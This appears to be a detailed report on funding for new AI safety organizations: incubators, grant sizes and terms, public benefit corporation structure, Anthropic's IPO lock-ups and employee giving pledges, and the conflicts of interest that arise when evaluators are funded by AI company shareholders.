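BlueDot Impact pays for people to come to San Francisco for its five-day Incubator Week and offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitch it backs. Manifund reports that earlier cohorts had 50 participants in all and raised more than $10 million from outside funders. That averages more than $200,000 per participant, though one or two large deals could account for most of the total. In October 2026, BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people start businesses, announced Fulcrum, a program that begins with a seven-day remote challenge.

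| Source | What it pays | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Angel investors | Often tens of thousands of dollars each | Shares, often through a SAFE |
| Halcyon Futures | Grants up to $3M, or investments up to $5M and sometimes more | Shares if it invests |
| Surplus | $100,000 | A SAFE that converts to 5% if the cap applies, and a summer in the program |
| Catalyze Impact's pilot | Introductions to seed funders | Time in the program; each funder set its own terms |
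| Incubator Week | Up to $200,000 | Five days in San Francisco |
| Fulcrum | Possible BlueDot grants, or fellowships and investments from Entrepreneurs First; no amounts published by November 1, 2026 | A week for the challenge |

A company can also take grants, which leave its ownership unchanged. In September 2026, Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human experts, announced a $5 million safety research fund that accepts public benefit corporations and small startups in the US and UK. The fund excludes startups that sell AI training data.

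Habryka told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never produced valuable work themselves in the field where they wanted to incubate projects. He made a tentative exception for Surplus, whose organizers had built software that people in the field use. His test is also a good one for founders, because the people running a program that takes 5% of a company should give advice worth that much.

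*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* describes safety founders who raised too little money too late, then spent time fundraising that they could have spent on their work. It attributes this to their reluctance to admit that they were running a startup, and recommends following the standard advice on when and how much to raise.

### What a safety company can sell

Organizations can sell safety work when it solves a problem the customer already has. AI developers and the businesses that use their models will pay for evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it fails. They may also pay for assurance, an independent check that a system meets some standard, if a regulator, an insurer or their own customers ask for proof. Interpretability tools, such as Goodfire's, can help engineers learn why a model misbehaves. Security products like TamperSec's protect expensive hardware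 and the models that run on it.

A commenter on BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* adds two more products: monitoring for sensitive industries, and software that catches jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) while the model is running. *AI safety needs startups* points out that most AI is deployed outside the leading labs, so the market extends beyond a handful of AI developers.

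Other work has no obvious buyer. If Resolution's theoretical research succeeds, every AI developer could use the published results for free, so none has much reason to pay for them in advance. A group that campaigns for stricter laws, or protects employees who report wrongdoing at an AI company, would struggle to find customers among the companies it criticizes. Even *The case for AGI safety products*, which argues for more safety companies, acknowledges that much of the field's research doesn't suit a for-profit.

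Surplus took on projects that fall in between, including websites that explain AI risk to the public, tools that help people reason and coordinate, and software for the safety community itself. Manifund and Lightcone expected the customers to include charities newly rich with money from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and described "a $100B market waiting to be constructed". They suggested funding public goods that nobody will buy through prizes, payments for past results and promises to buy a product once it exists.

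Chen argues that nonprofits will need many tools and services as their budgets grow, and that charging each other a fair price would be healthier than giving everything away. He cites the conference series EA Global, which learned something about how much attendees valued it when it began charging for tickets.

Prices impose some discipline on vendors. A charity that pays $30,000 for software has to give up something else, so the purchase is better evidence of demand than polite praise for a free product. But the charity is spending donated money, so a generous donor can keep a weak vendor in business by funding its customers. These sales also don't bring in an independent source of money. The Next Web observed in September 2026 that money from founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all comes from the same few AI companies.

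### The argument over revenue

Supporters of for-profit safety companies argue that they have access to more capital. BlueDot Impact notes that venture funding is far larger than philanthropic funding. Companies can also attract staff with shares as well as salaries. *The case for AGI safety products* predicts that automated safety research, in which AI systems do much of the work, will need a scale that companies usually handle better than nonprofits, and that billion-dollar safety companies will eventually appear. If people who care about catastrophic risk don't build them, others may do so purely for profit, and probably only after the dangers have become obvious.

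*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* expects that, in the longer term, successful companies will also have money to invest in other safety work and will train skilled people who care about it.

Chen adds that a company can earn revenue only by producing something that someone values, while a research nonprofit can go for years without such a test. The test is useful to founders building a monitoring tool, who can learn within weeks if nobody uses it. It matters less for dangers that haven't appeared yet, because customers can't tell whether a product would stop them.

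BlueDot Impact concedes much of this, writing that "markets are terrible at pricing safety" and that, without regulation, companies cut corners and leave society to bear the risk. BlueDot still thinks a company may be the most effective way to do safety work. That is plausible for risks that customers bear themselves, but much less plausible for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have been customers.

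*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that AI companies already spend a certain amount on safety for commercial reasons, and that outsiders who do similar work usually don't change the overall level of safety much. For example, if a developer wants its model to resist jailbreaks well enough to keep its business customers, a startup that sells it a cheaper filter may only let it spend less on its own safety team. By this reasoning, ambitious research and policy advocacy do more good because they can change how much safety companies provide, but they are also among the hardest kinds of work to sell.

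The argument applies best to startups that sell to leading AI developers. A hospital or a bank that uses AI agents probably wouldn't build its own monitoring, so a good product could make it safer. A product can also make a new rule possible. Lawmakers can't sensibly require tamper-resistant AI hardware until someone makes it. TamperSec also hopes its boxes will help countries verify that others are keeping to a treaty on AI.

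Critics also expect revenue to change a company's priorities over time. An evaluator that depends on three AI developers for its income has a reason to judge them leniently, since a developer that dislikes a harsh report can hire someone else. Investors may prefer selling a product to thousands of ordinary businesses over building a difficult test for a few frontier models. The commenter on *AI safety needs startups* who favored safety companies admitted that, so far, such companies have "a very bad track record" of sticking to their mission.

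Nonprofits have a similar problem because they have to please funders, and a group with one large funder may be as cautious as an evaluator with one large customer. But a funder that cares about safety at least wants the work to reduce risk, while a customer often wants something else, and the company's success depends on how much that overlaps with reducing risk. Before taking an investor's money, a founder should ask whether customers would pay for the version of the product that reduces catastrophic risk, or only for an easier one.

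### How far a public benefit corporation protects the mission

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation when it took investors' money, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to fund for-profits with any other structure through Project Tailwind. This structure makes it harder for shareholders to sue for failure to maximize profit if the directors turn down a lucrative contract because it would undermine the company's stated purpose.

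It does much less to restrain directors who want the contract, because Delaware law largely lets them decide how to balance profit and purpose. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the purpose, and the shareholders who can sue would gain most from the contract.

Shareholders can also remove a company's public benefit purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary company with the board's approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes, down from two-thirds. The founders' protection therefore depends on how much of the company they still control after the SAFEs convert into shares.

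If founders accept Surplus's $100,000 for 5% and another $500,000 at a $10 million cap for a further 5%, they and their staff own 90% once both SAFEs convert. If new investors buy 20% of the company in each later round, that share falls to 72% after the first round, 58% after the second and 46% after the third. The investors can then outvote the founders and staff if they act together. This could happen sooner if staff leave and keep their shares.

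Founders can protect the mission by keeping shares with extra votes, or by giving a nonprofit a special share that can block a sale or a change of purpose. Both are easiest to arrange before the first large round, when investors have the least power to object. Some investors will offer less money on those terms or decline to invest, which is useful for a founder to know before taking their money. Without such arrangements, public benefit status mostly protects directors who already want to put the mission first.

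### Coefficient Giving and the malaria charity

Coefficient Giving mainly makes grants, but it expects to make several investments in AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years. This creates a conflict of interest, because Coefficient also funds work on AI policy. If it paid a think tank to argue for mandatory testing of AI models while owning part of a company that sells the tests, it could profit from a law it had helped promote.

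On October 22, 2026, Coefficient said that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, will keep a financial interest in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will immediately donate any shares it receives to that charity, which pays for mosquito nets and doesn't expect cash from the shares for some time. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

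The gift removes the direct financial motive. If mandatory testing makes the company more valuable, the gain pays for mosquito nets, and Coefficient can't spend it on its own programs or return it to its donors.

An indirect motive could remain, because Coefficient already supports the same charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was providing $212 million of a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the charity later sold its shares for $50 million, Coefficient could cut its own donations by that amount and be about as well off as if it had kept the shares. It may not want to, since the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years. Coefficient could still have made the separation cleaner by promising not to reduce its other donations in response.

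The policy can't remove non-financial motives. Grantmakers who recommended a company will want it to do well, and may listen too readily when it explains which regulations would help. The policy also doesn't cover AI shares that donors hold for other reasons. The words "by default" allow exceptions, which Coefficient would need to disclose for outsiders to trust the arrangement.

Donating the shares may also leave the company's mission less protected. A safety funder with a large enough stake would be well placed to sue if a public benefit corporation neglected its purpose. Once Coefficient donates its shares, the right to sue normally passes to a malaria charity that has no expertise in AI and good reason to want the highest price for the shares. Coefficient could compensate by writing safety conditions into the investment contract before donating them.

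## Donors whose wealth is shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving plans to give away the shares it buys in AI companies. People who founded, worked for or invested early in these companies own far more shares, and many say they will give much of this wealth to charity. The largest promises come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. But several things have to happen before promised shares become a grant that a new organization can use to pay salaries.

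### From shares to a grant

AI companies usually pay employees partly in shares. The shares vest over several years, so employees gradually come to own them as they stay at the company. While the company is private, there is no open market for its shares, so even an employee with valuable vested shares may have little cash to give.

The company can help by arranging a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from its staff. Anthropic opened one in February 2026, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $380 billion. Current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers, apparently because many staff expected the company's value to rise soon. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed nine months later. Employees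 who waited could give far more, but too late for a charity that needed the money in March.

Once a company is listed, shareholders can sell on an exchange, but employees usually have to wait. Under a lock-up, they agree not to sell most of their shares for a set period, so that a rush of sales doesn't push the price down.

A donor who is free to transfer their shares can give them to a donor-advised fund. The charity that runs the fund sells the shares and keeps the proceeds until the donor recommends a grant. It then checks that the recipient is eligible before paying the grant.

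Vesting and lock-ups end on known dates, but money may stay in a donor-advised fund for years. These funds have no annual payout requirement (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The donor gets the tax deduction when the shares enter the fund, so recommending a grant sooner brings no further tax benefit.

US tax law is also why donors give shares instead of selling them first. Suppose an employee has shares worth $100,000 that cost almost nothing, and would owe 30% tax on the gain. Selling first would leave $70,000 to give and deduct from taxable income. If the employee gives the shares, the charity can sell them tax-free and keep the full $100,000, and the employee can deduct the same amount. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* calls this a double benefit and reports that several members of Congress are worried about the lost revenue.

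In any one year, donors can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of their income, though they can carry the excess into later years. This limit may slow some donors down, because someone with a modest salary and $20 million in shares has a reason to spread the gifts out.

### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table combines the schedule in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the final deadlines that Canelakes reports.

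| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million more |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million more |
| January 19 | Up to 353 million more |
| February 2 | Up to 353 million more |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion more |
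| Mid-May 2027 at the latest | Most holders' remaining shares |
| November 18, 2027 at the latest | The co-founders' remaining shares |

Shares worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83 were available on the first day, so employees eager to give did not have to wait until spring 2027. But the company capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until that spring. The co-founders can sell some of their shares at around the same time. The rest could be unlocked before November if Anthropic publishes its third-quarter results early enough.

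A founder who hears in December that an Anthropic employee wants to donate should ask whether the money is already in a donor-advised fund. If it isn't, the grant could easily take until summer.

### Pledged, transferred and granted

News reports often add together money that donors have pledged, transferred or granted. Donors have promised pledged money but still control it. Transferred money has moved into a fund or other body set up to give it away. Only granted money has reached an organization that can spend it.

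The largest and least certain pledge is from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have all promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In October, Sataua (2026) counted 1.69 billion shares among them in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Using an outside estimate of the founders' holdings, Transformer calculated that the pledge was worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February valuation. At the offering price it was worth $112 billion, so the pledge's value roughly tripled in nine months. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

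Employees' pledges are smaller, but Anthropic adds to them. About half of the staff take part in its donation program. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones, so an early employee's $100,000 pledge can become $400,000 for charity. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion. If those estimates are right, about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher match. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense.

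Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The company says it does most of its public-benefit work, including safety research, in-house, so the fund may not give much to outside safety groups. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, and it will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

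The table values all of these shares at $83.

| Source | Pledged or set aside | Transferred | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | $112B | No figure | No figure |
| Employees | About $20B | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic's match | About $46B | No figure | No figure |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70B | All of it, to a company Anthropic owns | No timetable announced |

The amounts set aside add up to about $248 billion, more than 130 times what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Their value also changes by billions of dollars from day to day. By Canelakes's calculation, the combined value of everything except the founders' pledge fell by $12 billion between November 19 and 23, which is more than six years of AI safety funding at the 2026 rate.

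The gifts made around the time of the listing were much smaller and mostly unrelated to AI safety. In November, Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy program and the charity GLIDE. The US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would soon donate to a government savings program for children. Anthropic had also given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards, as political spending, not charity.

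Nobody knows how much of the pledged wealth will go to AI safety. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. But they were a small part of the workforce, and effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare. If only 1% of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to AI safety, the field would receive about $660 million, over a third of what its funders expected to give in 2026.

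Opinions also differ on how quickly these donors will give. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised funds that Anthropic works with, and his business depends on such donors. He told Pollard that people in AI are younger and "are giving now". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Both could be right if employees make small gifts soon and the co-founders take years to make large ones.

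Few of these donors will publish an application form. Many may give through advisers, who know which organizations need money. Coefficient Giving is looking for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and in October it named a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists, according to Manifund. Longview Philanthropy advises people who give at least $1 million a year. Money given through Coefficient or Longview would let existing funders grant more, but it wouldn't give founders a new place to apply. Employees who prefer to choose projects themselves could become self-funded regrantors.

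### Two early investors

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, SFF's two main donors, both invested in Anthropic early. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) dates to May 2021. By then he had been funding AI safety through SFF for two years, with money that could not have come from Anthropic. It is harder to say how much of his later giving depended on the stake.

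Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The stake is closer to becoming grants than the wealth the co-founders have pledged, because it no longer belongs to the donors. But founders of new organizations can't tell from the transfer when the grants will be made or who will decide on them.

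### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation also depends on the value of one AI company, through its stake in OpenAI. It supports medical research, civil society, and what it calls "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. If the foundation gives the $250 million that Manifund expects in 2026, only part of it will go to the work that most AI safety organizations do.

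Founders can't apply for this money, because the foundation has published no application route for AI safety work. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience team. Only three of its members are publicly named, and in August the foundation described the team as "still small". According to Manifund, the foundation is hiring a program officer for AI model safety, who may become the most useful person there for a founder to know. Until that person starts, such a small team will find it easier to make a few large grants than to investigate many new groups.

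### Paying the people who judge you

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new Anthropic model could help someone build a biological weapon. The finding might delay the model's release or persuade lawmakers to restrict it, and Anthropic's shares could fall. If the evaluator depends on Anthropic's shareholders for next year's salaries, it has a reason to soften the report. Outsiders know this, so they have a reason to doubt the evaluator even when it honestly reports that a model is safe.

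The conflict of interest comes from the shares a donor keeps, because shares already given away can't make the donor richer. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of equity at the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is about $44 million each on average, though early employees have far more than recent hires. A 1% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $440,000, more than twice BlueDot's largest Seed Grant. One report from a new organization is unlikely to move the price that much, but a law that kept new models off the market might.

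After the co-founders keep their promise, their remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion each on average at the offering price. They would also keep their influence. A company they jointly own has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although a separate trust elects most of the board. Sataua found that a co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how that company votes.

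Anthropic's leaders also seem to worry about these incentives. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to saying they wouldn't be happy (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The candidate also wanted to do the most good, and many donors probably have similarly mixed motives.

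The conflict-of-interest argument is most convincing for evaluators, because their main product is a judgment that others can trust. Anthropic partly accepts this argument. Its updated safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies commission independent reviews, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares but depends on shareholders' donations could meet the requirement and still have much the same incentive as a shareholder. If those donors held Anthropic shares, a harsh report on OpenAI would also be suspect, because they would profit from a rival's trouble.

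An interpretability group, which studies how models work, has less opportunity than an evaluator to flatter Anthropic when its donors work there. It publishes methods that other researchers can check, and Anthropic benefits if the methods are good. The donors could still influence which questions the group studies, such as by favoring tools that suit Anthropic's models. The group therefore has reason to disclose the gifts and look for other funders, but little reason to refuse the money. If it begins to use its tools to certify models as safe, it should follow the stricter rules for evaluators.

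The more likely problem for **a group campaigning for a pause** is that shareholders won't fund it at all. A pause could cost them a lot of money, and those who work at Anthropic presumably think its work should continue. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Critics can also point to Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. But Coefficient could have turned the group down for other reasons, such as doubts about its methods. Tallinn is an investor who does support restrictions, and his stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches.

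Refusing donations would protect the evaluator but do little for the pause group, which needs donors who don't own AI shares. The evaluator's refusal also can't prevent a subtler problem that Transformer describes. Many people at the organizations that monitor Anthropic share a worldview with its employees. If the employees give mainly to groups they already agree with, those groups will grow without having to change their reports to please donors.

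### Where organizations draw the line

The policies in this table come from Transformer, which published them in March 2026, and for Astralis from Manifund.

| Organization | Money from AI companies | Money from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests models | Refuses | Refuses it from executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts | No policy reported |
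| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it from companies that develop or deploy frontier AI | Refuses |
| Astralis Foundation, a funder | Refuses it from major AI companies | Refuses |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No policy reported | No published policy |

METR's written policy would apparently let it accept money from an Anthropic engineer it doesn't work with, even if the engineer owned $44 million of shares. METR told Transformer that it has generally been stricter than its policy in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

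The rules also barely cover investors. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, promised METR up to $2.2 million in SFF's 2026 round. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from AI company employees, but Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, including Moskovitz, also invested early in Anthropic. Both cases are much less troubling than a donation from Anthropic's chief executive would be, because Tallinn and Moskovitz made their fortunes elsewhere and Moskovitz has given up his stake. But a new organization that copies METR's or Tarbell's wording should decide whether its policy also covers investors, former employees and the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a nonprofit.

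### The case for taking the money

People who work on AI models may be unusually good at choosing which safety projects to fund. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who often criticizes effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry, because they are experts in it. Evan Hubinger's early support for Timaeus is an example of an Anthropic employee spotting a project before most funders did, although Hubinger was giving away other people's money. Expertise is less reassuring when donors choose who will judge their employer, because they also know which questions would be awkward for the company.

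Refusing the money can also leave good work undone. METR can turn down a donor because it has others, but a new evaluator with three months' runway may have to close if it does the same. It would then produce no more reports, including unbiased ones.

Astralis shows that a funder can grow without this money. It says no single donor dominates its fund. It raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and by August 2026 it had mobilized over $60 million for that year. Its success suggests other donors exist, but a funder with staff in three countries can look for them much more easily than two founders.

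A new evaluator could accept money from AI company employees on terms that limit their influence. If a donor pays for two years in advance, they can't threaten to withhold next month's salaries. The evaluator could also keep these employees' donations to a small share of its budget and publish their names. Donor-advised funds complicate both measures, because they usually let donors give anonymously. An evaluator that wants to know who funds it would have to turn down anonymous grants, or at least ask the fund to confirm that the donor doesn't own shares in a company the evaluator tests.

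## How large first grants are, how long they last and on what terms

Two years of funding up front would give a new evaluator some independence from its donors, but few first grants last that long. BlueDot Impact's Seed Grants cover at most 12 months. Coefficient Giving offers up to three years, but only at its higher tiers, which start at $2 million.

### Published ranges and actual grants

The table combines ranges Manifund collected as of November 1, 2026 with the three tiers Coefficient Giving set for Project Tailwind, its call for founders. The last column divides the largest grant by the longest period to give an idea of the size of team it could support.

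| Source | Amount | Period | Largest grant per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 6–12 months | $17,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Not published | – |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 so far in 2026 | Not published | – |
| Halcyon Futures, for nonprofits | Up to $3M | Not published | – |
| Tailwind "pre-seed" | $200,000–$2M | 9–18 months | $111,000 |
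| Tailwind "seed" | $2M–$20M | 18–36 months | $556,000 |
| Tailwind "scale" | $20M to more than $200M | Not published | – |

BlueDot's maximum grant would pay for one experienced researcher for a year, or two founders on modest salaries. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, expects to make few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future.

Tailwind's "pre-seed" funding is usually a research or planning grant. A planning grant pays founders to develop their idea, look for colleagues and test the approach, so they can find out whether their organization should exist. The "scale" tier is partly for established organizations, but Coefficient would also use it to launch a new one with an exceptional founding team, much as it had done with Resolution.

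Actual first grants have mostly been near the bottom of this scale. The next table shows early grants to eight organizations that started in 2021 or later. Six of the amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of past recommendations, and each is the organization's first entry there. The other two come from Open Philanthropy's and Manifund's records.

| Organization | Amount | Date | Funder |
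|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | $214,000 | Second half of 2022 | SFF |
| FAR AI | $524,000 | Second half of 2022 | SFF |
| Apollo Research | $1,535,480 | June 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | 2023 | Manifund regrantors |
| Palisade Research | $370,000 | Second half of 2023 | SFF |
| Orthogonal | $55,000 | Second half of 2023 | SFF |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | 2024 | SFF |
| Poseidon Research | $675,000 | 2026 | SFF |

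The median of the eight grants is about $440,000. Six fall within Coefficient's "pre-seed" range, and none of the eight reaches its "seed" tier. Only Timaeus's grant is clearly the organization's first outside money. Apollo already had some starter funding, and any of the other organizations may have had an earlier grant from another funder, so the true first grants were probably smaller on average.

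The largest first grants have grown. Resolution's firm commitment of $108 million is about 70 times Apollo's startup grant. It is hard to tell whether first grants have grown in general, because no database marks which grants are first ones. SFF's average recommendation rose from about $390,000 in 2025 to $549,000 in the 2026 Main Round, but both averages include renewals. Large early sums aren't entirely new, since SFF recommended $3.2 million in the first half of 2023 for the Alignment Research Center's model-testing team, which later became METR.

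Small grants don't seem to have grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 fast grants from the program that began in 2022, with a median of $40,000. The median Speculation Grant was also $40,000 among the organizations that SFF recommended in 2025. The comparison is rough, since many of the 2025 grants were for $10,000 or $20,000 and may have served mainly to get an applicant into the round. But the Transformative AI Fund has also kept the LTFF's usual range of $10,000 to $150,000. Founders who need money for a pilot are applying for about as much as before, although well-known founders can now raise far more than in 2023.

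### Ten months of money

Suppose a new group receives $400,000, close to the middle of the second table, and spends $40,000 a month on three people and some computing power. The money lasts ten months. If the next grant takes five months from application to payment, the founder must apply by the end of month five. The application can describe only five months of work, including the weeks the founder spent opening a bank account and hiring.

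The next table keeps the five-month wait and changes the grant or the spending.

| Case | Grant | Monthly spending | Runway | Latest time to reapply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $400,000 | $40,000 | 10 months | End of month 5 |
| Longer grant | $800,000 | $40,000 | 20 months | End of month 15 |
| Higher salaries | $400,000 | $50,000 | 8 months | End of month 3 |
| Heavy computing | $400,000 | $80,000 | 5 months | The day the money arrives |

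If a grant covers ten months of spending and the next one takes five months to arrive, the group can work for five months before it has to reapply. Doubling the grant triples that time to 15 months, while a 25% rise in spending cuts it by 40%, to three months. A group that plans to train or test large models should therefore ask for its computing costs separately, or get free computing from a company, before it agrees to a total.

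These dates also assume that the first funder the group asks says yes. A founder who wants two months in reserve, to approach another funder or give staff proper notice, has to apply by the end of month three in the starting case. If the group hires slowly and spends only $20,000 a month for its first three months, the money lasts a little longer, eleven and a half months, but its results will probably come later too.

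A grant of $150,000 would last this group less than four months, which is shorter than the wait for the next one. Small funds can pay for a pilot or one founder's time, but they can't support a team of three until its next grant. With Project Tailwind, founders can apply for more money whenever they are ready, perhaps within three months if one of their ideas is working. A founder with a nine-month grant and a five-month wait for the next one would need to apply by month four anyway.

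Coefficient also encourages founders to pay themselves properly and to offer salaries high enough to attract talented people. That is sensible if the grant grows to match. If the budget is fixed, higher salaries shorten the runway, and the talented people they are meant to attract may hesitate to join a group that can promise them only eight months.

### What the terms allow

General support can go toward anything within the organization's purpose. A restricted grant pays only for an agreed project, so a founder whose plan changes needs the funder's permission to spend the money differently. Nearly all of SFF's recommendations are for general support. When a fiscal sponsor receives the money, the support is for the sponsored project, not the sponsor as a whole. Even flexible money has limits, and Manifund recipients, for example, sign an agreement to use their grant only for charitable purposes,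 according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*.

Under Coefficient Giving's rules, an organization with a restricted grant must return any money it hasn't used by the end date, unless it gets an extension. Money already promised under a signed contract counts as used. Spending before the grant's official start date doesn't count, so a founder who hires early after hearing good news from a grantmaker may have to pay the first month's salary from other funds.

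Many funders cap overhead, meaning costs such as rent and accounting that aren't specific to one project. Coefficient allows universities 10% on top of a project's direct costs and usually allows other organizations 15%. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science and technology, capped overhead at 10% in its most recent call for AI projects, which typically offered $30,000 to $100,000.

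These caps can be a problem for a project with a fiscal sponsor. At 15% of direct costs, a $400,000 grant includes at most about $52,000 for overhead. A sponsor that takes 15% of the whole grant would charge $60,000. If Coefficient counts the fee as overhead, the fee alone would exceed the cap, before any other overhead such as accounting. A sponsor that charges 7% of spending would take about $26,000, or two-thirds of a month's runway in the starting case. Not all of the fee is an extra cost, because the founder would have to pay for some of the same services without a sponsor.

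Some funders pay in instalments. This protects them if a team breaks up, but the founder can't count the later payments as runway until the conditions for them are met. Matching pledges are stricter, because the money depends on other donors. SFF lets applicants choose a matching rate from 0.25 to 4, which is the number of dollars its donor will pay for each dollar the organization raises elsewhere. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) chose 0.25 for a pledge of $696,000, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect the full amount. A new organization may not have other donors to ask, as GovAI does, but it still has a reason to accept a matching pledge, because SFF's software gave a boost to applicants who did.

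Reporting requirements are fairly light. When Coefficient pays through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the foundation sometimes requires written reports, but Coefficient advises spending as little time on them as possible because it typically doesn't read them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks for no reports, though whoever pays the grant might. SFF says it generally doesn't follow what recipients do afterwards (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

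The paying body can also affect whether a US charity keeps the more favorable status of a public charity. To keep it, a charity normally has to show that enough of its money comes from the public. Grants from Coefficient's donor-advised funds count toward this test, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation don't, so a charity with one large funder has reason to ask which of the two will pay.

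Founders outside the United States face more checks. Coefficient must usually either monitor how a foreign nonprofit spends the grant or establish that the nonprofit is equivalent to a US charity, and the process commonly takes 45 to 90 days. An organization that already has a certificate of equivalency can skip most of it. SFF can recommend grants to nonprofits in most countries, but not in those the US government calls foreign adversaries. For companies, it is limited to the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, with possible exceptions on stricter terms.

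A company that applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may be offered either an investment or a grant that leaves its ownership unchanged. By default, SFF's 2026 rules require recipients to release the intellectual property they create, including software, for anyone to use. This condition could matter more to a startup than the amount it receives. The rules make exceptions for designs that would work less well if attackers could study them, such as hardware that reveals tampering. A startup that hopes to sell its code should negotiate this condition before it spends the money on its main product. Coefficient funds for-profits under Tailwind only if their work has a clear charitable purpose, and expects these grants to take longer than grants to nonprofits.

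### A recommendation is not yet money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes grant recommendations, which donors and the organizations that hold their money then have to carry out. SFF says it "doesn't distribute any grants" itself. In its 2025 announcement, it warned that some recommendations "might not be finalized as grants" if the donor found them too difficult or time-consuming to complete.

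On October 3, 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, three days after announcing the round's results. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the money. SFF had previously recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's work in 2025.

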